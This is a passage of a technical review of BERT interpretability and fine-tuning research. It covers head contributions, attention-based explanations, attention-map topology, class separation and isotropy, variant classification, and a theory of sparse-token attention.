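Instead of removing a head, one could try to follow its output through the network. In Bonino and colleagues' account, a layer joins the twelve heads' outputs side by side and adds them directly to X, so each head keeps its own block of 64 columns. The heads' outputs stay separate until the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network adds them together. They conclude that the information about which head produced what is then completely lost.

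BERT mixes the heads earlier than this, in the output projection, which Bonino and colleagues leave out. Layer normalisation also mixes the blocks, although they treat it as keeping them separate. Its mean and standard deviation depend on all 768 entries, so changing one head's output changes every block. Adding the blocks together doesn't necessarily destroy information, because the feed-forward layer's first matrix turns 768 numbers into 3,072, which is normally enough to recover the original 768.

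Cirrincione correctly says that the output projection mixes the heads, but he also claims that no linear map can recover a single head's contribution from the result. For BERT-base, he puts the ambiguity at 704 numbers per token, or 360,448 for a text of 512 tokens.

The claim is false if the output projection W is invertible, as a 768 by 768 matrix almost always is. Write a token's twelve head outputs side by side as c, a row of 768 numbers. The projection, ignoring its bias, gives s = cW, so c = sW⁻¹. The first 64 entries of c are the output of the first head. If P is a matrix that keeps those 64 entries and sets the others to zero, then

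contribution of head 1 = sW⁻¹PW

which is a linear map of s. This requires knowing the weights, but not the other heads' outputs.

For example, suppose two one-dimensional heads output 3 and 1, and the projection matrix W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The projection gives (4, 2). Half the sum of these numbers is 3 and half their difference is 1, so we have recovered both outputs.

Different outputs of the same head always make different contributions, because the head's part of the projection is a 64 by 768 matrix of rank 64. Cirrincione's proof wrongly assumes that they can make the same contribution. The figure of 704 is the number of output components from the other eleven heads (11 × 64). Cirrincione also remarks that the joint map from head outputs to their sum is "generically bijective", so one can normally reverse it, but that it loses which component belongs to which head. However,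 one can already read this from the columns of c, since the model's weights fix their order.

He also tested a symmetry with random matrices of BERT's size. He multiplied a head's value weights by an invertible 64 by 64 matrix and its part of the projection by the inverse. The attention output changed only by rounding error, which shows that the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary. Each head's contribution after the projection also stays the same, so the heads are no harder to tell apart.

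In the next step, the layer adds the original token vector, and the head outputs can no longer be recovered from the result. If that vector is (1, 2) in the example, the sum is (5, 4). Head outputs of 3 and 0 with a token vector of (2, 1) would give the same sum. For each token, the sum has 768 known numbers, but the head outputs and token vector together have 1,536 unknown ones, so in general no linear map of the sum can recover the head outputs. Cirrincione is right that the feed-forward block receives only this sum, but an analyst can record every head's output before the addition.

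Tracing a head's contribution further through the encoder requires assumptions. The heads' contributions still add up after layer normalisation if we hold its standard deviation fixed, but not after the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block. Suppose two heads each add 1 to a unit whose other inputs total −1. The unit outputs GELU(1) ≈ 0.84. Removing either head gives GELU(0) = 0, a fall of 0.84, while removing both gives GELU(−1) ≈ −0.16, a fall of 1.00. The separate effects add up to 1.68, so any method that divides the 1.00 between the heads has to choose a rule for doing so.

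### Predicting which words people would highlight

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network, ExpNet, to find important words from the attention in BERT-base's last layer. For each token, its 24 inputs are the attention weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a score between 0 and 1. ExpNet has 417 parameters, and BERT stays fixed.

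The training labels were words highlighted as reasons for the correct classification. People highlighted the words in HateXplain, a set of offensive posts, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet highlighted them in SST-2 and CoLA. For the test sets, people did all the highlighting. Mihaila always trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third, using only texts that BERT had classified correctly. The table shows F1 scores for agreement with the human highlights.

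| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| ExpNet, weights from [CLS] only | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| ExpNet, weights to [CLS] only | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Average attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| LIME (removes words and refits a simple model) | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |

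ExpNet beats all existing methods on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it. The other methods had to mark a fixed number of words per text (3 for SST-2, 9 for HateXplain and 15 for CoLA), while ExpNet could mark any number. Fifteen words is nearly the whole of a typical CoLA sentence, so most of the other methods found almost every word the annotators had highlighted but also marked almost everything else. On SST-2, ExpNet marked about 2.3 times as many words as the annotators did.

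Marking many words is a good strategy under this score. The paper also tested random marking, although its CoLA and HateXplain results appear to be swapped. After correcting this, random marking has a precision of 0.259 on SST-2 and 0.388 on HateXplain, so people highlighted roughly 26% and 39% of the words. Marking every word would then give an F1 of 2 × 0.259/1.259 ≈ 0.41 on SST-2 and 0.56 on HateXplain, both higher than ExpNet's scores. ExpNet does clearly better only on CoLA, where marking every word gives about 0.35.

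AUC is a more informative measure because it doesn't depend on the number of highlighted tokens. ExpNet's AUC for ranking these tokens above the others was over 0.7 on all three tasks, where chance is 0.5, though some gradient-based methods did slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain. The last layer's attention evidently contains some information about which words people consider important.

Mihaila measures how well the words ExpNet highlights match the words people choose, arguing that deleting words to test their effect creates unnatural texts. This measure doesn't show whether the highlighted words caused BERT's label. A classifier can reach the right label for reasons no annotator would give, and ExpNet would still highlight the words that people prefer.

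In the table, the weights from each token to [CLS] did best on HateXplain, with an F1 of 0.503. Yet these weights can't have influenced the label, because only the [CLS] row affects it in the last layer. They contain information that the model's last step doesn't use, as with the phrase boundaries in Elazar and colleagues' experiment.

### The shape of an attention map

*Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Kushnareva et al., 2021) used topological features of attention maps to distinguish machine-generated text from human writing. These features describe how tokens connect but not which words they are. One way to compute them is to link two tokens whenever the attention between them exceeds a threshold, then count the separate groups of tokens and the independent loops. Repeating this with different thresholds gives a list of numbers for each map.

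In the three-token example from the beginning, the larger of the two weights between each pair of tokens is 0.665 for "not" and "good", 0.665 for "not" and [SEP], and 0.245 for "good" and [SEP].

| Threshold | Links | Separate groups | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling the tokens leaves the number of groups and loops unchanged. If a classifier can still use these counts to detect generated text, the attention maps must contain information about the text's origin beyond the identity and order of the words. This information may be indirect, since sentence length and punctuation also affect the counts.

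In this approach, a separate classifier assigns the label from the topological features. An encoder fine-tuned for the same task assigns its label from the [CLS] vector and might not use these features. One could test this by changing the encoder's attention weights so that the loops disappear but the head outputs stay the same. In long texts, the 447 free directions per row leave some room for such changes. Removing the loops this way might change the topological classifier's label but could not change the encoder's.

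## How does fine-tuning separate the classes, and when does attention help?

A fine-tuned BERT assigns its label from the final [CLS] vector, h. With two labels, only the difference between the classifier's two rows of weights matters. If w is that difference and b is a constant, the label depends on the sign of

s = h · w + b.

The two classes must therefore end up on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The extra layer in Bonino and colleagues' classifier applies a tanh function, which allows a curved boundary.

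Fine-tuning minimises log(1 + e^(−m)), where m equals s for examples of the first label and −s for examples of the second, so m is positive when the predicted label is right. If training could move each [CLS] vector freely, every step would move it along w towards its correct side, by an amount proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 on the boundary and 0.018 at m = 4. It never reaches zero, so training keeps moving the classes apart even after it classifies every training example correctly. Examples near the boundary move more than those far on the correct side, which bunches each class together along w. The loss does not directly move the vectors in the 767 directions perpendicular to w.

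In a real network, fine-tuning moves the vectors by changing the weights in twelve layers. All texts share those weights, so it can't move each vector separately.

### Which layers change

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing. For 5,000 tokens, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of token vectors in a layer, once in the original model and once in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that fine-tuning had left the relations between tokens unchanged.

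Fine-tuning hardly changed how the layers nearest the input represented Wikipedia sentences. For MNLI, the correlation between the original and fine-tuned models was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. For SQuAD, the vectors stayed close to the originals up to layer 7, and for parsing they began to differ around layers 4 and 5. The changes were larger on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia.

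Freezing layers gave similar results. Accuracy on MNLI didn't drop much as long as the last two layers could adapt. SQuAD needed more than three adaptable layers, and parsing needed even more. Fine-tuning also preserved most linguistic information. Probes for eight grammatical and semantic properties lost at most 2.9 points, and some gained.

The correlation of 0.84 may understate the change, for two reasons. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a single rogue dimension largely determines which tokens have similar vectors in layer 11 of BERT-base. If the models here had such a dimension too, a high correlation could mostly mean that fine-tuning left that dimension unchanged. The 5,000 tokens were also a random sample, so few were [CLS], the only token whose final vector affects the MNLI label. The freezing experiment avoids both problems and supports the same conclusion for MNLI.

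### How far the classes move apart

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) measured class separation directly by grouping vectors with the same label into as few clusters as possible without letting the regions the clusters span overlap. If each label needs only one cluster, flat boundaries can separate the labels. The study also trained a small two-layer network on the frozen vectors to measure accuracy. The table shows results for the last layer of BERT-tiny, which has only two layers and 128 dimensions.

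| Task | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3,936 | 20 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Dependency relation | 653 | 46 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| Function of a preposition | 402 | 40 | 74.1 | 74.4 |
| Role of a preposition | 46 | 46 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| Type of question | 399 | 51 | 68.1 | 84.0 |

Fine-tuning simplifies the arrangement of the classes, but the number of clusters doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy improves. For parts of speech, the number of clusters fell by a factor of almost 200, while accuracy rose by less than a point. One reason is that the two-layer network can draw curved boundaries, so it could already separate scattered classes before fine-tuning.

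Question type, which has 50 labels, gained by far the most. It is the only one of the five tasks that uses the [CLS] vector. Pre-training does little to make [CLS] encode the question type, so fine-tuning probably had more to add there than in the vectors of individual words. The gain was smaller in BERT-base, from 85.2% to 90.4%.

In BERT-base, the labels of the other four tasks were separable even before fine-tuning, but separability is easy to achieve in 768 dimensions. A flat boundary can split any 769 vectors in general position into any two groups, so two labels with few examples will almost always be separable.

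Distances between clusters are more informative. Zhou and Srikumar measured the gap between two clusters by fitting the boundary that stays as far as possible from both. During fine-tuning, the distance from each label to its nearest neighbour grew. Wider gaps lower the loss, which keeps falling as m grows, but Zhou and Srikumar found the result surprising because the labels were already separable and the loss has no explicit term for widening the gaps. Layer normalisation limits how far the model can widen the gaps by lengthening its vectors, and the clusters moved in different directions rather than just spreading outwards.

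To test whether wider gaps between classes go with higher accuracy, they fine-tuned BERT-base on one task and measured its vectors on another, labelling the function of prepositions. One of the fine-tuning tasks, labelling the role of prepositions, is similar to this target. Another, part-of-speech tagging, gives all prepositions the same label and so should push their vectors together.

| Fine-tuned on | Average change in distance to the nearest label | Accuracy on preposition function (%) |
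|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part of speech | −1.68 | 83.24 |

The order matches the prediction, which makes this better evidence than a correlation found afterwards, but it covers only three changes on one task. Part-of-speech training may also have discarded information about the prepositions, which would shrink the gaps and lower accuracy without either causing the other.

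Distances between labels in the training data can also be a poor guide to distances in new data. In BERT-small, the researchers correlated the distances between labels in the training set with those in the test set. For preposition function, fine-tuning lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.44 and accuracy from 86.3% to 85.1%. The correlation fell in every task where they could measure it, though accuracy usually rose. A classifier can apparently separate its training examples in ways that don't fully carry over to new ones.

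### Tight classes and even spread

If fine-tuning gathers each class into a tight cluster, it may also make the vectors less evenly spread. Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that tight clusters and an even spread are incompatible. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, which for each vector is (q − p) / max(p, q), where p is its average distance to the others in its class and q is its average distance to the vectors in the nearest other class. The score approaches 1 when classes are tight and far apart.

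In their proof, Mickus and Attieh argue that good clusters need short distances within each class, while an even spread needs long distances between all vectors. The second claim doesn't hold in general, because doubling every distance leaves IsoScore, their measure of even spread, unchanged. They acknowledge that their derivation drops the denominator that would account for this.

Three classes are enough for a counterexample. Suppose all the vectors of the first class are at (1, 0), those of the second at (−0.5, 0.87) and those of the third at (−0.5, −0.87), with equal numbers in each. The points form an equilateral triangle, and the variance is 0.5 in both directions. The silhouette score and IsoScore are both perfect.

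In BERT, collapsing each class to a point does conflict with isotropy, because there are far more dimensions than classes. If each of k classes collapses to a point, the points vary in at most k − 1 directions. Two classes leave one direction out of 768, which gives an IsoScore of 0. Eight evenly placed classes of equal size leave seven, which gives 6/767 ≈ 0.008. Full isotropy would require at least 769 classes.

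The classifier can also be accurate without the classes collapsing completely. With two labels, it ignores how far the vectors spread at right angles to w. But if all vectors have the same length, collapse gives the lowest loss, because a larger component in any other direction leaves a smaller one along w. Layer normalisation gives BERT's vectors roughly equal lengths, so long training should favour tight classes even where accuracy doesn't require them.

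Mickus and Attieh tested their claim by training a linear classifier together with the text or word vectors, treating every vector entry as a free parameter. Over 1,000 updates on four tasks, silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell. The same happened on eight GLUE tasks with vectors from three sentence encoders. The direction of the change is consistent, but the strong correlations between the two measures (Spearman correlations below −0.998 in the first four tasks) add little evidence, because any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during training will have a rank correlation near −1. The experiment also left out the encoder and used no new texts, so it doesn't show how much these scores would change in a real BERT.

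Other tasks work better when the vectors are spread evenly. People use a whole range of scores when they rate how similar two sentences are, and vectors in a few tight clusters can't reproduce that range well. In Mickus and Attieh's review of the literature, evenly spread vectors did better at rating word and sentence similarity, at matching texts across languages and at search. But in one of the studies they cite, enforcing an even spread while fine-tuning for sentence similarity made the results worse.

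More recent measurements show the contrast within single models. Tsukagoshi and Sasano ran embedding models on the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts, using different prompts to get vectors suited to either classification or similarity ratings. The first two models in the table are encoders, and the third comes from a large text generator.

| Model | Prompt | Intrinsic dimension | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
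| mE5-large-instruct | classification | 21.9 | 0.019 |
| mE5-large-instruct | similarity | 35.0 | 0.140 |
| Nomic | classification | 27.8 | 0.156 |
| Nomic | similarity | 32.8 | 0.213 |
| gte-Qwen2 | classification | 22.0 | 0.005 |
| gte-Qwen2 | similarity | 38.5 | 0.078 |

The texts and weights stayed the same, so the prompts must have caused the difference. With classification prompts, the vectors vary in fewer directions. A few directions can be enough for classification. Using only two of its 3,584 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification tasks, slightly more than the older encoder E5-large scored with all 1,024 of its own. But the Wikipedia texts had no class labels, so the table shows that the vectors are spread less evenly, not necessarily that they form tighter clusters.

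### Classifying virus variants

Bonino and colleagues' case study is a classification task of this kind. They collected 49,403 distinct SARS-CoV-2 gene sequences from the public database GISAID. Each sequence belongs to one of eight variants, such as Alpha, Delta or Omicron. Each token is a 12-base piece of the spike gene and starts 9 bases after the previous one does. They fine-tuned BERT-base for two passes over 39,522 of the sequences and kept the other 9,881 for testing.

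The paper describes the accuracy as very high but gives no figure. *BERT Classifies SARS-CoV-2 Variants* (Ghione, Lovino and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same classifier with two of the same authors, reports an F1 score of 98.59% on test data. The two papers may not have used the same sequences.

A score like that doesn't show that the task needs BERT. Mutations in the spike gene largely define the variants, so a model only has to recognise some of them. In *Enhanced deep Convolutional Neural Network for SARS-CoV-2 variants classification*, Awe, Obura and colleagues (2025) used a network with no transformer layers and about 2.45 million parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million. It reached 99.91% accuracy on its test set and 99.0% on a separate set of 8,585 sequences. The comparison is loose because they used different data and only five variants, but it makes it plausible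 that BERT succeeded just by recognising some of these mutations.

The way the sequences are split into tokens may make the task easier still. Changing one base replaces one or two of the roughly 425 tokens, but a deletion can replace many more. Alpha lacks amino acids 69 and 70 of the spike protein, which removes six bases from the gene. Bonino and colleagues align the sequences to a reference but don't say whether deleted bases leave a gap. If they leave no gap, the tokens that follow start six bases further along and contain different strings. Alpha also lacks amino acid 144, which removes three more bases. Tokens start nine bases apart, so after this second deletion they are the same strings as in the reference, apart from other mutations, but one place earlier. The two deletions would therefore replace about 25 tokens, and a classifier could detect this without relying on any particular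 token. Some Omicron sequences share the first deletion, but Omicron also has more than 30 other mutations in this gene.

The attention maps and the cone index plot all come from correctly classified sequences, so we can't tell which features of the network's behaviour its success depends on. A misclassified sequence might show the same gates and the same rising cone index.

Checking this would be fairly easy. If about 1.4% of the 9,881 test sequences were misclassified, which the F1 score suggests but doesn't establish, there would be around 140 errors to compare with correct classifications of the same variants. A logistic regression on token counts, or a version of BERT with every attention weight fixed at 1/n, would show how much of the task can be done without attention.

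An intervention could then test the gates. Suppose a vertical line in an Alpha sequence falls on a token that distinguishes Alpha from Delta. If the head passes on evidence for the variant, replacing that token's value vector with the one from the matching position in a Delta sequence should shift the model's prediction towards Delta. Replacing the value vector of a token that receives little attention should have a smaller effect. The researchers would need to choose the heads on one set of sequences, test them on another, and repeat the test on the same number of randomly chosen heads.

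Ghione and colleagues argue that BERT extracts relevant biological information by attending to particular areas of the gene. A match between highlighted areas and known mutations is useful evidence, but not conclusive. Awe and colleagues used gradients to find the important positions in their own network, and Alpha's peak matched the deletion at positions 69 and 70. They also found a signal in the first 500 bases of all five variants, but some of that signal may come from sequence alignment rather than mutations.

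### When few tokens carry the signal

Attention should help most when few tokens are informative and their positions vary. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) study a simplified version of this problem in which they can calculate the classification error.

Each text has L tokens, and each token is a vector of d numbers. In a negative text, all the numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. In a positive text, R tokens at random positions also have θξ added to them, where ξ is a fixed unit vector and θ is the signal strength. The classifier has to learn ξ and determine whether a new text contains it.

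The model scores each token x_k by its dot product with a learned query q, then takes a weighted average of the tokens:

f = Σ a_k x_k,  with a_k = exp(β x_k · q) / Σ_j exp(β x_j · q).

The model assigns the label from the sign of f · w + b. β controls how sharply attention concentrates on the highest scores. When q = 0, every token has weight 1/L and the model reduces to the pooled classifier, a linear classifier on the plain average.

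Averaging the tokens dilutes the signal. Along ξ, their average has a signal of θR/L and noise with a standard deviation of 1/√L, so the signal-to-noise ratio is θR/√L. If half the texts are positive, the best pooled classifier has an error of Φ(−θR/(2√L)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a fixed number of informative tokens, θ has to grow with √L to keep the error constant. Concatenating the tokens instead of averaging them doesn't remove this requirement, because the signal's position varies from text to text.

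Attention can pick out the informative token. If q points along ξ and β is large, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the largest component along ξ. In a negative text, the largest of L random components is about √(2 log L), which grows very slowly with L. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the error of the best attention model tends to zero as texts get longer, if θ stays above √(2 log L) by a fixed factor.

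The table shows roughly how large θ must be for a 1% error when one token carries the signal and half the texts are positive. The last column applies if ξ is known and the model puts all its attention on one token.

| Tokens in the text | θ needed with averaging | θ needed with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 53 | 6.1 |
| 512 | 105 | 6.4 |
| 8,192 | 421 | 7.0 |

A vector of 768 entries with standard deviation 1 has a length of about 28, so a normalised token vector could easily contain a component of 6.4 but not one of 105, at least before BERT applies its learned scale. When only one of 512 tokens is informative, no linear classifier on the average of the token vectors could do this well.

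Attention's advantage over averaging depends on how rare the informative tokens are. If 17 of the 512 tokens carry the signal, averaging needs a θ of only 6.2. If Alpha's two deletions change 25 of 425 tokens, and training gives those tokens' vectors a common component, averaging needs a θ of about 3.8, and attention would help much less.

Barnfield and colleagues also prove that replacing softmax with a fixed function of each token's own score, such as a logistic curve, brings back the √L requirement. Their function gives positive weight to a token with a score of zero and has no adjustable threshold. With a threshold high enough to reject the noise, it could also find the informative token. The result therefore shows that the model has to suppress weak scores, which functions other than softmax could also do.

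### How the query learns where to look

The table assumes that ξ is known, but in practice the model has to learn it. Barnfield and colleagues analyse a short training procedure that splits the training texts into two sets and starts with q, w and b at zero.

The first gradient step, on the first set, changes w and b but leaves q at zero, because attention can't affect the output while w is zero. The new w points partly towards ξ, since positive texts contain slightly more of ξ on average. For example, if there are as many texts as dimensions, 20% of the texts are positive and three tokens carry a signal of strength 6, the paper's formula gives a cosine similarity between w and ξ of 0.75 for texts of 10 tokens, but only 0.16 for texts of 512.

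The second step changes q. For each text, it multiplies w by a matrix that describes how the tokens spread around their mean, then moves q towards the product if the text is positive and away from it if the text is negative. The tokens of a negative text spread evenly in all directions, so on average the product keeps the direction of w. Those of a positive text spread further along ξ, so the product lies closer to ξ than w did. With more training texts, the cosine similarity between q and ξ approaches 1 or −1, and the gap shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of texts in the first set.

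A value near −1 means the model attends to the tokens least like the signal. This can happen when positive texts are rare, because the many negative texts dominate the update. A larger first step in b can prevent this. After that step, the model already predicts negative by default, so negative texts produce little error and positive texts dominate the update instead.

Finally, the researchers keep q fixed and train w and b fully on the second set.

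### Predicting the error

The formula for the final error applies when d and the number of texts are both large, with their ratio and L held fixed. It relies on splitting each token vector into components along q and ξ and a remainder in the other d − 2 directions. The attention weights depend only on the component along q, so the remainder is ordinary random noise whose size depends on how concentrated the weights are.

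The main unknowns are then the components of w along q and ξ, the size of its component in the noise directions, and b. A set of equations determines them from the text length, the strength and rarity of the signal, and the amount of data. The test error is the probability that the resulting score has the wrong sign.

In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, the measured errors matched the formula closely. In one setting, each text had 10 tokens, and in half the texts one token carried a signal of strength 5. The pooled classifier would misclassify 21% of new texts in this setting even with unlimited data, and the trained attention model did better.

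With squared loss and almost no penalty on large weights, the gap between each model's error and its final value shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is now the number of texts in the second set. The classifier that joins all the tokens into one vector ends up with the same error as the pooled one but needs about L times as much data to get equally close. According to a formula that Barnfield and colleagues derive partly by heuristic steps, it can also fit L times as many training texts perfectly, but this is evidently not a sign of a better classifier here.

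If too little data or badly chosen step sizes leave q poorly aligned with ξ, the attention model can have a higher error than the linear classifiers, even with unlimited data in the final stage. The model then attends to the wrong tokens, which is worse than attending to all of them equally.

The theory covers a much simpler model than a 12-layer BERT. It has one head in one layer, and its query is the same for every text, whereas BERT computes the [CLS] query from the text. It has no separate key and value weights, no residual connections and no feed-forward blocks. Training starts from zero rather than from a pre-trained model, and updates q only twice. The tokens are independent noise, with no grammar or word order.

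The closest match in BERT is the [CLS] row of a last-layer head, which also takes a weighted average of token vectors for a classifier. But the signal that such a head picks out may depend on several words. In "The film was not good", "good" is evidence for the wrong label until the model combines it with "not". Earlier layers can change the vector of "good" to reflect the negation before the last layer attends to it. A theory with a single layer and a fixed signal doesn't cover that step.
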